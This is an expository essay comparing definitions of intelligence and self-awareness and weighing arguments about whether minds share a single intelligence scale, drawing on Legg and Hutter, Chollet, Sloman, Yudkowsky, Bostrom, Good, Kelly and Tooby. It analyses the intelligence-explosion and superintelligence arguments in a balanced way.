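# Intelligence, self-awareness and the place of human minds among possible minds

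## What intelligence, self-awareness and possible minds mean

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. The word applies to people, animals and, since the middle of the twentieth century, machines, but it has no agreed technical meaning. Modern intelligence testing began in 1905, when Alfred Binet in France assembled thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, to assess children with learning problems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want a definition that also fits a chess computer or a chatbot. Philosophers have long asked where the human mind stands among all the minds that exist or could exist. Self-awareness, a mind's representation of itself, is relevant to that question because many people think it sets humans above everything else. Both terms have several meanings, and some disputes about them persist because the two sides are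 using different ones.

### Three ways to define intelligence

The broadest definition comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected definitions from psychologists and looked for common features. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment, most involve succeeding at something, and many stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the individual knew in advance what it would face. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. The definition does not mention reasoning, memory or planning. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allow that another mind might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans lack.

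In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than as success at tasks. If two people both speak decent Portuguese, one after three months of lessons and the other after ten years, they are equally skilled, but on Chollet's view the faster learner is more intelligent, at least for languages. The full definition takes account of the range of tasks the learner can master, how much it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzle test for machines, points out that developers can use unlimited training data or built-in knowledge to give a system skill, which hides how poorly it generalises. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt those puzzles, found that some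 with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey measured efficiency by running cost, which is related to Chollet's measure but not the same, but the comparison does show that systems with similar scores can differ greatly in other ways.

A much older answer defines intelligence by the tests. After the First World War, Americans argued in public over the intelligence scores of army recruits. The journalist Lippmann (1922) complained in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because the results came as numbers, readers easily mistook the test for something like a ruler. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed to define intelligence as "what the tests test". Boring meant this as a modest starting point, to hold until observation allowed a wider definition, though people have quoted it as a joke ever since. Boring had two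 observations to go on: adults' scores barely change when they retake a test, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on another. Boring explained the pattern by a "common factor" at work in every test (a forerunner of what psychologists now call the general factor, or *g*), together with special abilities peculiar to each test. The common factor is like an engine's power, and a special ability is like the machine that uses it. Neither appears without the other, so no test can measure pure intelligence. Boring saw no paradox in the low scores of some competent army surgeons, who had the knowledge and skill but had presumably taken longer to acquire them.

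Legg and Hutter give a very low intelligence rating to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Their measure adds up an agent's success over an enormous range of environments, and Deep Blue succeeds in only one. They place it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations, because such a program can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

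Chollet's definition also puts Kasparov ahead, but for a different reason. Kasparov learned to play, whereas Deep Blue's engineers supplied most of its skill. A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. If Deep Blue were bundled with ten thousand other hand-made programs, each excellent at one task, and a switch that picked the right one each time, the bundle would do respectably on success across environments. But it would be as hopeless at learning new skills as Deep Blue was alone.

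Deep Blue has no intelligence score under Boring's definition. Boring considered the similar case of animals in a maze or puzzle-box, and refused to count their results as a measure of intelligence until someone had shown, by correlation, that the common factor was involved. The same would apply to a chess computer's results. Kasparov can take the intelligence test and get a score, but winning at chess would not guarantee a high one, any more than skill at surgery did.

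If definitions of intelligence describe different things, asking which one is right may be a mistake. Paul Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, thinks they do, and sorts them by what they describe. "Immediate" intelligence is acting rationally here and now. "Cumulative" intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. "Full-spectrum" intelligence adds many more items, including language, feelings, collaboration and self-awareness. Rosenbloom tentatively suggests adaptivity as the core they all share. If self-awareness is part of the definition, a mind without it is less intelligent by stipulation, and we can no longer ask whether self-awareness helps a mind do anything. The broad definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, leaves that question open to experiment.

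### Narrow, general and human-like ability

A narrow ability covers one task or a few closely related ones, as Deep Blue's did. A general ability covers many tasks, including tasks that nobody had in mind when the system was built or trained. The difference is one of degree. One can treat generality as only breadth of performance, measured by a system's average score on tasks drawn from a large pool, or one can suppose that something inside the system, its intelligence, explains that breadth.

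In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers should keep the idea that intelligence is broad but drop the idea that it is an inner trait. They compared language models (AI systems trained to predict text) on Chollet's puzzles and on a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that a model with a better puzzle score was not necessarily the one people preferred. This is a fair reason for caution about the puzzles but weak evidence against an inner trait, since two poor measures of a real trait would also disagree.

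Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and call a system more general the less its successes scatter along the difficulty axis. But it is hard to separate breadth from strength in a formula, and theirs gives an awkward result. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond comes out as eight times less general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, because the stronger system's successes are spread over a longer piece of the axis.

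General ability need not be human-like either. Chollet built the ARC puzzles on assumptions about objects, numbers and space chosen to be as close as possible to those humans are born with, and ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as matching human learning efficiency. This is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but a mind with other starting assumptions might fail the puzzles and still do very well in surroundings that suited it.

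People who test animals have long faced this difficulty. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, so an experimenter who relies on pictures will underrate them. Replacing the human standard with a purely biological one does not obviously help. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by the number of surviving offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The intelligence quotient (IQ) does not carry over to other minds either, because it compares a person with other people, and Legg and Hutter expect some machines to differ from others by many orders of magnitude.

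### Four things that go by the name of self-awareness

"Self-awareness" is, if anything, a less clear term than "intelligence". It usefully refers to a system's representation of its own body, abilities, knowledge or current state, which need not involve any feeling. Four things need to be distinguished.

A *model of one's own body* is a running estimate of where the body's parts are and what they can do. It lets a person scratch an itch in the dark or turn sideways without thinking to get through a half-open door. A factory robot arm has a simple body model, since its controller stores the lengths of its segments and tracks the angles of its joints, but nobody supposes that the arm reflects on its own thinking. The mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to find a mark on itself, bears most directly on this bodily kind of self-representation.

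*Metacognition* is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A student uses it when she skips a question she thinks she would probably get wrong, and so does a man who doubts his memory of locking the door and goes back to check. Metacognition doesn't require a body. An e-mail filter does a little of it when it passes messages to a human because its confidence is low.

*Introspection* means reporting one's own internal states from access to those states. A patient who tells the doctor that the pain is dull and comes in waves is introspecting. A man who concludes that he must be hungry because it is two o'clock and he has just snapped at a colleague is not introspecting, because the colleague could have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Philosophers say that the patient has *privileged access*, meaning information about the state that an outside observer lacks. The student's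 metacognition may involve no privileged access if she judges her chances on question seven from her past marks in algebra. And the patient can describe the pain without assessing any thinking. Read literally, the definition of introspection also covers a laptop that displays its own battery level, so which states a system can report, and how it accesses them, matter more than whether it can report any.

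*Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience, such as the taste of coffee or the sting of a paper cut. A creature has it, in the usual phrase, if there is something it is like to be that creature. A newborn may well feel pain without having opinions about its own thinking or being able to report anything, so felt experience probably does not require metacognition or introspection.

The robot arm, the e-mail filter and the laptop suggest that simple forms of self-representation can exist without consciousness. Whether the rich forms found in people can do so is disputed. In a 2018 talk published by Edge, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan leaned towards the view that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness, but added that one must first separate the different aspects of consciousness. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) goes further and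 suggests that consciousness has no important effect on behaviour, citing thought experiments about intelligent agents that lack it. These thought experiments show that people can imagine such agents, but they are much weaker evidence that evolution or an engineer could produce one.

### From the ladder of nature to a space of minds

For most of Western history, the standard picture of how minds compare was the ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*. It grew out of Aristotle's view that plants take in food and grow, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. Medieval writers extended it down to stones and up to angels and God. Everything has one place on the ladder, and each thing has what the things below it have, plus something more. Biologists and computer scientists, including Legg and Hutter, still refer to "higher" and "lower" animals.

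Evolutionary theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree as the account of how species arose. A living chimpanzee is a cousin of humans with an equally long line of ancestors, not an earlier stage in human evolution. But related species can still differ in ability, and the family tree does not show whether they can be ranked in a single line by it.

The British computer scientist Aaron Sloman took up that question in 1984 in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman started by noting that adults differ from infants, that humans differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and that all of these differ from machines. Even two identical computers can behave quite differently if they run different programs. He wanted to give up both the search for one great boundary between things with minds and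 things without, and the idea of a smooth spectrum from less mind to more. He expected the space of possible systems to be "richly structured", with many divisions and "not two but many extremes", which the ladder cannot represent because it has only one top and one bottom.

The paper set out to survey what different minds can and cannot do, including what they do inwardly, such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, and to explain those abilities by the mechanisms that produce them. In later work Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", the sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. Whether one design is better than another then rarely has a yes-or-no answer, because it may do better in some respects and worse in others, and the niche determines which respects matter. Sloman told Ball that the 1984 paper had barely begun to explore the subject and that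 people had largely ignored its ideas, but Ball reports that several leading AI researchers credit it with a catalytic effect.

Shanahan's "possible minds" include those of the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Yampolskiy tries to make the idea exact by treating every mind as a program, and so as a string of binary digits, and then argues that there are infinitely many. If a mind has a favourite number, copying the mind and raising that number by one produces a new mind, and this step can be repeated forever. The proof works, but only because it counts minds as different on trivial grounds, and it has no bearing on how far minds can differ in ability. Neither does Yampolskiy's remark that humans occupy a tiny part of the whole, since any finite group is a tiny part of an infinite collection. Yampolskiy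 also notes that all minds can be listed in order of the numbers that encode them, but that order doesn't reflect anything people care about. It is much harder to find an order in which later minds are more intelligent.

Recent attempts to map possible minds look more like biology. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and place known systems along several axes. Their map of life without brains, for instance, has axes for spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development, and runs from bacteria and slime moulds to "xenobots", small systems built from living animal cells. The known systems fall into clusters with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering,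 and they regard much of the empty space as room for minds that nobody has made yet. But the apparent size of a gap depends on how the axes are drawn, and they say that positions on this map are only relative, so the map is better evidence that known minds form clusters than that the clusters are far apart.

Minds may differ along many dimensions and still fit a useful scale, just as mountains differ in shape, rock and age but can be ranked by height. The first dispute is whether intelligence has anything like height, or whether every ranking of minds depends on an arbitrary choice of what to count. People who accept a scale still disagree about whether humans are near the top or the bottom of it. Some truths may also be beyond any human mind, however long it worked on them, but within reach of another kind of mind. It also remains to be shown whether self-awareness adds abilities, so that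 a system that represents its own body, knowledge or states can do things that an otherwise similar system cannot.

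## The view that there is one scale and humans stand low on it

Some people who accept a single scale of intelligence think that humans stand near the bottom of it and fail to notice because they mostly compare themselves with one another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a diagram in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On Yudkowsky's much longer line, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line extends right, past anything that has ever lived. He fills the far end with planet-sized computers from science fiction. He admits that fiction is not evidence, but thinks it helps people imagine a world in which the cleverest human is not at the top of the scale.

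The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the same line into a forecast in a 2015 talk, quoted in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015). AI starts at zero. After many years of hard work it may reach the level of a mouse, after many more the level of a chimpanzee, then that of the village idiot, and moments later it overtakes the physicist Ed Witten. In Bostrom's words, the train "doesn't stop at Humanville Station". His line represents general ability rather than skill at one task. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess eighteen years before the talk, but Bostrom still thought a machine that could move through clutter as well as a mouse was in the future.

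### The shared brain design

In his diagram of intelligence, Yudkowsky puts Einstein beside the village idiot because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he considers any genetic differences between them minor "engine tweaks". He says the chimpanzee's brain is much further from theirs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had come across the idea of planet-sized brains at twelve, but that doesn't answer Hofstadter's objection.

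The list of brain parts is weak support, because a chimpanzee has all of them too. Yudkowsky himself, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), describes human brains as looking like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. The same report contains a better argument for a shared human design, although he uses it there for another purpose. Suppose gene B helps only those who also carry gene A. While A is rare, most carriers of B gain nothing, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation and soon separates the pair. So B cannot spread until A is common, and a gene that depends on both cannot spread until both are common. Nearly everyone must therefore share any mental machinery with many interdependent parts, and people differ mainly in small changes that work independently of one another. By the formulas Yudkowsky uses, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a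 6% chance of ever taking over a population, and needs some 875 generations to do so among half a million individuals. So Einstein can hardly have had a complex new mental organ that his neighbours lacked.

This is good evidence that humans are close together in design. But the line in the diagram stands for intelligence, and a small difference in design can make a large difference in performance, just as changing one character can fix a program. Yudkowsky's own example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without a brain anywhere near twice the size. The diagram has an order but no unit, so "close together" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what distance along the line measures. If it measured contributions to physics, Einstein would be far to the right, and the village idiot and the chimpanzee would both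 be at zero. If it measured the ability to hold a conversation, cook a meal and understand what other people want, the two humans would be close together and the chimpanzee a long way behind.

Defenders can fairly reply that achievements exaggerate the differences between minds, because they also depend on schooling, luck and getting there first. And if a few changes to a single brain design separate an ordinary person from Einstein, larger changes might do much more. Hofstadter's spacing would then make the right-hand end of the line more plausible, provided that the gains from better design don't run out just beyond Einstein.

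Yudkowsky thinks the human brain is badly suited to much of the work scientists do. Natural selection shaped it for tasks such as hunting and arguing over how to share meat, and people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Chess gives a fairer comparison with computers, because Kasparov could use much of his brain to play it. By Yudkowsky's figures, a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between its neurons, each active up to a hundred times a second, for a total of up to 10¹⁶ events a second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second, several million times fewer. The ratio is only suggestive, because a neural event and a computer operation are not the same thing. Still, it was clearly possible to play chess much better than the best human. There may be much less room to improve on human vision or face reading,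 because natural selection has worked on these abilities for far longer than chess has existed.

### Bostrom's selection argument

Another argument for placing humans low starts from the way they arrived. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". They fill that niche, he added, because they got there first, and not because they are especially well adapted to it. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

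1. Evolution raises the intelligence of a lineage in small steps.
2. Below some level of intelligence, no species can start a technological civilisation.
3. A lineage that rises in small steps will be only a little above that level when it first crosses it.
4. Culture changes much faster than genes do, so civilisation begins before evolution can add much more.
5. The first species to start a civilisation is therefore close to the minimum, and on Earth that species is *Homo sapiens*.

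Culture changes faster than genes do. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) calculate that a gene that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 230,000 years to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. Humans lived by hunting and gathering for at least 200,000 years and have farmed for only about ten thousand. A gene with a 10% advantage would need 2,300 years, so some evolution could have happened since farming began, but they report that selection in nature is usually weak.

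The small steps are less certain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The existence of humans therefore can't show that a smooth path leads up to them. Intelligence might depend on rare designs that evolution finds only by extraordinary luck, and such a design could be well above the minimum. They find that the evolutionary record rules out many versions of this idea but, on some assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence, not all of them. The fossil evidence tends to favour small steps, at least in the last few million years. Yudkowsky reads the growth of brains in human ancestors as steady or slightly accelerating.

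The argument also depends on intelligence having been the last requirement to be met. Besides intelligence, starting a civilisation takes hands, a sociable way of life and probably a tolerable climate. If human ancestors were clever enough long before one of these was in place, their intelligence could have risen well above the minimum before civilisation began. A species with better hands or a better climate might also have managed with less intelligence, so "stupidest possible" is too strong. A more careful claim is that humans are probably not far above the minimum intelligence their own lineage needed to start a civilisation.

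But even this version concerns only the bottom of the range and doesn't show how far the range extends above humans. To argue that there is a lot of room above them, one needs to know why evolution stopped where it did.

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest a useful test for any proposed improvement to the human body or mind, which is to ask why evolution hasn't already made it. For intelligence there are several good answers. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Shulman and Bostrom add that cleverer animals often take longer to mature, and that learning ability is less useful where life is short. None of these constraints determines how intelligent a mind can be. A machine's size isn't limited by a birth canal, and it can use silicon chips, which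 evolution had no way of making.

Yudkowsky argues that more thinking was still worth having while human brains were growing. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, brains should then shrink, just as a household with enough light spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Instead the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain circuits must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He acknowledges that the evidence has limits. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the pressure for size seems to have eased. Natural selection also favors reproduction rather than understanding, and competition for mates could have greatly rewarded being only slightly cleverer. Together these arguments make it likely that better minds than human ones are possible, but they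 leave the size of the gap unknown. Estimating it depends on measurements of the human range and on physical limits.

### Whether language was a single jump

Many people find the gap between humans and chimpanzees the most persuasive evidence that the scale extends far above humans. As Yudkowsky puts it, "we landed on the Moon and they didn't". If a brain four times the size, with better circuits, made that much difference, another such improvement might make as much difference again. But humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk and write, so part of what made the Moon landing possible may be these advantages rather than the power of a single brain.

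*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post that describes itself as "free speculation", develops this into an objection. The post supposes that humans have an inborn capacity for complex language that other animals lack, but are otherwise only perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Language lets knowledge build up over generations, which could account for most of what humans have done. A species can gain language only once, though, so the next improvement in brains might bring much less. AI development might therefore produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

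The figure of one and a half is a guess and, like the diagram, has no unit. Direct evidence about humans without language is also poor. In the discussion of the post, its author mentions Genie, a girl who spent her first thirteen years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. When she was fourteen, researchers put her mental age between five and eight. But she had also been severely abused and given almost nothing to occupy her mind, so nobody can say how much of the deficit came from the lack of language.

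One reply is that language and intelligence are hard to separate. If engineers linked the brains of chimpanzees so that each could pass its skills directly to the others, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. This is a plausible intuition, not an experimental result. It shows that language alone wouldn't have been enough, but not that the gains from language can happen again.

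Defenders of the long scale also reply that humans may have barely begun to share knowledge. A teacher needs years to pass on part of what she knows, while a computer can copy a whole program. One commenter on the post applies Bostrom's reasoning to language, arguing that humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, or their rapid progress would have started sooner.

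The first small improvement in sharing knowledge could still have been worth more than all later ones. Yudkowsky imagines a thousand people who can pass on 1% of what they learn, and so outdo a hundred million who can pass on nothing. It doesn't follow that a thousand people with perfect sharing would outdo a hundred million who can pass on 1%. He responds with the example of the printing press, a later improvement whose gains seem to have been larger than those from speech or writing. This is some evidence that better sharing still brought large returns, but many other changes between the first printed books and the steam engine could also have contributed to those gains.

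The post's author accepts that AI systems would gain a lot from copying themselves, but thinks this advantage is different from greater intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the distinction is weaker for the group as a whole, since a group that shares everything it learns will achieve more. But it still matters for the diagram, which ranks individuals. For example, a thousand copies of Einstein in constant contact could achieve much more than one Einstein, though each copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

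Yudkowsky is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed thresholds such as language. He finds it much harder to believe that so young a species has already crossed every important threshold, when human brains can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own workings or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. He also concedes that records of past growth can hardly settle the matter. The language objection seriously weakens the case for using the Moon landing to measure what better brains can do, but it gives no reason to think human brains are near a limit.

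### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines might pass humans and keep going is older than the diagram. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, gave the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough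 to tell them how to control it. Yudkowsky's quotation omits that proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Good's definition does not depend on a single scale, because a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity ranks above humans however one weighs the activities. The writer Kevin Kelly, who rejects any single scale, could still accept that ranking if such a machine existed.

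The explosion requires a further assumption about how much each improvement helps with the next. If the first machine is better than its designers by one unit, and each new machine adds *k* times the gain before it, the total gain is 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on. If *k* is one half, the total never exceeds two units. If *k* is 1, every machine adds the same amount, and if *k* is above 1, each machine adds more than the last. The definition does not determine *k*, although Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably".

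Yudkowsky expects a large value, partly because humans have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as a machine could. He also cites fossil dates that give 1.8 million years for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* and 3.2 million for the step before it. If each advance were much harder than the last, the later step might have taken ten times as long as the earlier one. But, as he acknowledges, competition over brains probably intensified in the later period, so evolution may have done more work in less time. Yampolskiy expects that a mind improving itself would find many improvements early on and fewer in each later generation. Some problems also require a minimum amount of computation that no redesign can reduce. However, the view that humans stand low does not depend on an explosion, because machines could level off well above the human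 range even if their gains shrank with every generation.

### Minds as programs

Part of the case for placing humans low is numerical. Only about a hundred billion humans have ever lived, and Yampolskiy calls the differences between their minds trivial compared with the infinite range of programs he considers.

One of his own proofs shows why counting minds cannot establish where humans rank. Adding a one-nanosecond wait after each step of any mind's computation gives a new mind, a two-nanosecond wait gives another, and so on without end. If the original mind is human, this produces infinitely many minds that are slower than a human and no better at anything. One could argue just as well from these that humans stand near the top.

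We can't say where a randomly picked mind would fall on the scale without first choosing how to pick it. The programs on an infinite list can't all have an equal chance of being picked. The chances must add up to one, but infinitely many equal chances add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise. Some programs therefore have to count for more than others. If shorter programs count for more, much of the weight goes to very simple ones, such as the universal computer with 22 instructions that Yampolskiy is willing to call a mind, and humans may then rank rather high. If programs that engineers are more likely to build count for more, the result depends on the engineers' choices.

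Yampolskiy also argues that no human could fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This is true if full understanding means having a separate mental state for every state of the other mind, but people usually mean something less. A memory of 300 binary digits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet any electronics student can understand how it works. Having more states also doesn't by itself make a mind more able, since it could use all the extra states to store a longer number.

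Yampolskiy's more promising suggestion is that intelligence makes sense only in relation to problems, and that one could sort minds by the classes of problems they can solve efficiently. A mind that can solve everything another mind can, and more, would rank above it, as Good's machine would rank above humans. But this ordering leaves many pairs unranked, such as Deep Blue and a chimpanzee, because Deep Blue is better at chess and the chimpanzee is better at finding food in a forest.

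## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Some people think Deep Blue and the chimpanzee are a typical pair rather than an odd one. On this view, minds differ in the kinds of thinking they do, and a single scale of intelligence leaves out most of those differences. The arguments for this view vary a good deal in strength, and one of them, about how specialised humans are, is better support for placing humans low on a scale than for rejecting the scale.

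### Many kinds of thinking

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay for a general audience on his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The usual graph, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. Kelly prefers to compare minds to symphonies, which also differ in pitch, melody and tempo. He says no measurement ranks animals such as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, although it is dim in most other ways.

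Kelly also appeals to the branching tree of evolution, but the tree doesn't settle whether one can rank species by ability. The list of animals is a better argument, though it only shows that nobody has a scale yet. Intelligence may not be a single quantity, but the lack of a scale doesn't prove that. Temperature is a single quantity, and before thermometers nobody could have put eight warm stones in exact order of temperature.

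The conclusion that "smarter" means nothing goes too far. Kelly's list of possible minds that would be superior to human ones in some way begins with a mind like a human's that answers faster. It could do everything a human can in less time, so if the word "smarter" has any use at all, it applies to this mind.

### Choosing the weights

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful argument. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, then consider what it would take to turn it into a number. A researcher would have to sort all tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, test the system on every type and combine the results with a formula, perhaps one that penalises bad failures at important tasks. Some system might score 3.56. But another researcher could sort and weight the tasks differently,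 with equally good reasons, and get a very different number.

It doesn't help to count only the tasks that matter to people, because that favours humans from the start. Humans also succeed in very few places. Put a person in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or in the middle of the sky, and almost all of their plans fail at once. A dolphin could reasonably complain about human performance at echolocation. Counting every possible task would avoid the bias, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to list and weigh them. (Legg and Hutter's measure does cover all computable environments, but its weights also depend on an arbitrary choice.)

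Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman performance in unfamiliar patterns. Familiar intelligence is just intelligence that resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would. But humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that one absurd error is poor evidence that a system is unintelligent, and that a high IQ score is poor evidence of broad abilities. Their caution is sensible whether or not intelligence has a single scale, since one test covers very little of what a mind can do.

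Some comparisons hold under almost any reasonable choice of weights. In the decathlon, officials had to choose tables that turn times and distances into points. Other reasonable tables would sometimes change the winner, but none would put a typical office worker ahead of an Olympic decathlete. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If almost all plausible metrics agree about a pair of minds, one can rank that pair without knowing which metric is right. So their argument works well against a single correct number and against confident rankings of minds with very different strengths, but it doesn't undermine many other comparisons.

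### Better at everything

Some comparisons, like the one between humans and Good's ultraintelligent machine, don't need weights. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. Every major league centre fielder is far better than an ordinary person at each of these, and so is better at playing centre field, even though the job has many dimensions. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension of intelligence.

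Suppose three imaginary minds take tests of planning, memory and language, with scores out of ten:

| | Planning | Memory | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Mind B | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Mind C | 3 | 9 | 2 |

A beats B by three points in planning and by two each in memory and language, so A ranks above B whatever the weights. C has a better memory than A, so their order depends on the weights. If all three tests count equally, A averages 7.7 and C averages 4.7. If planning and language always have equal weight, C passes B once memory makes up more than about 41% of the total, and passes A once it makes up more than two thirds. The three minds can therefore rank in the order A, B, C, or A, C, B, or C, A, B.

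This way of ranking doesn't require a common unit. If someone marked the memory test out of a thousand, A would still beat B on it. But it does need a list of abilities. A reader commenting on the Princeton CITP essay points out that people know fairly well which skills make up centre fielding, and asks whether they know this for intelligence. The worry is justified, because if every conceivable task counts, no mind ever beats another at everything. For any two minds that sometimes act differently, one can imagine a world that rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does, and another that does the reverse.

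Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, avoids this difficulty by requiring a mind to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Someone still has to choose the domains of interest, but this is a much smaller choice than assigning a weight to each. The word "virtually" also allows the mind to do worse than humans in a few domains, and it would rank below them if one of those domains got nearly all the weight. With weights like these, a squirrel could count as more intelligent than a mind far ahead of it in science, language and planning, because the squirrel is better at finding acorns. This is not contradictory, but few people mean that by intelligence.

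A harder problem is that one mind may rarely be better than another at everything. If the abilities of two minds were independent, and each mind were equally likely to win any given test, the chance that one of them won all *n* tests would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in four for three tests, one in 512 for ten and about one in half a million for twenty, so with many tests almost no pairs of minds could be ranked. If minds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others too, complete superiority would be much more common. The number of pairs that can be ranked therefore depends partly on how strong that tendency is.

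### Whether every gain has a cost

Kelly doubts that any mind will beat humans in every respect. He notes that industrial machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people do, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Engineers have to make trade-offs, so Kelly expects a mind that does everything to do none of it very well, like a Swiss army knife.

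The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, states the trade-off as a law: "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He argues that because the universe is vast and brains are tiny, evolution kept shortcuts that fit into a brain by ignoring nearly everything. A shortcut for reading facial expressions, for example, might be useless or misleading for predicting where a rock will fall. Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm for intelligence and that adding transistors won't produce one. Intelligence grows when evolution or engineers add different specialised programs, which he calls "idiot savants", and get them to work together. One difficulty is deciding which program should take charge, as Tooby found halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with his need to reach a safe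 place.

Tooby's remedy weakens the law as an objection to ranking whole minds. If engineers add a useful program to a working bundle, and the bundle runs it only where it helps, the new bundle is at least as good as the old one everywhere and better somewhere, so it ranks higher. Tooby himself says that adding programs shrinks the area of collective stupidity but never eliminates it. However, the new program takes up space, and the bundle needs a way to detect when to use it. A brain of fixed size might have to give something up to make room, but engineers can give a machine more space.

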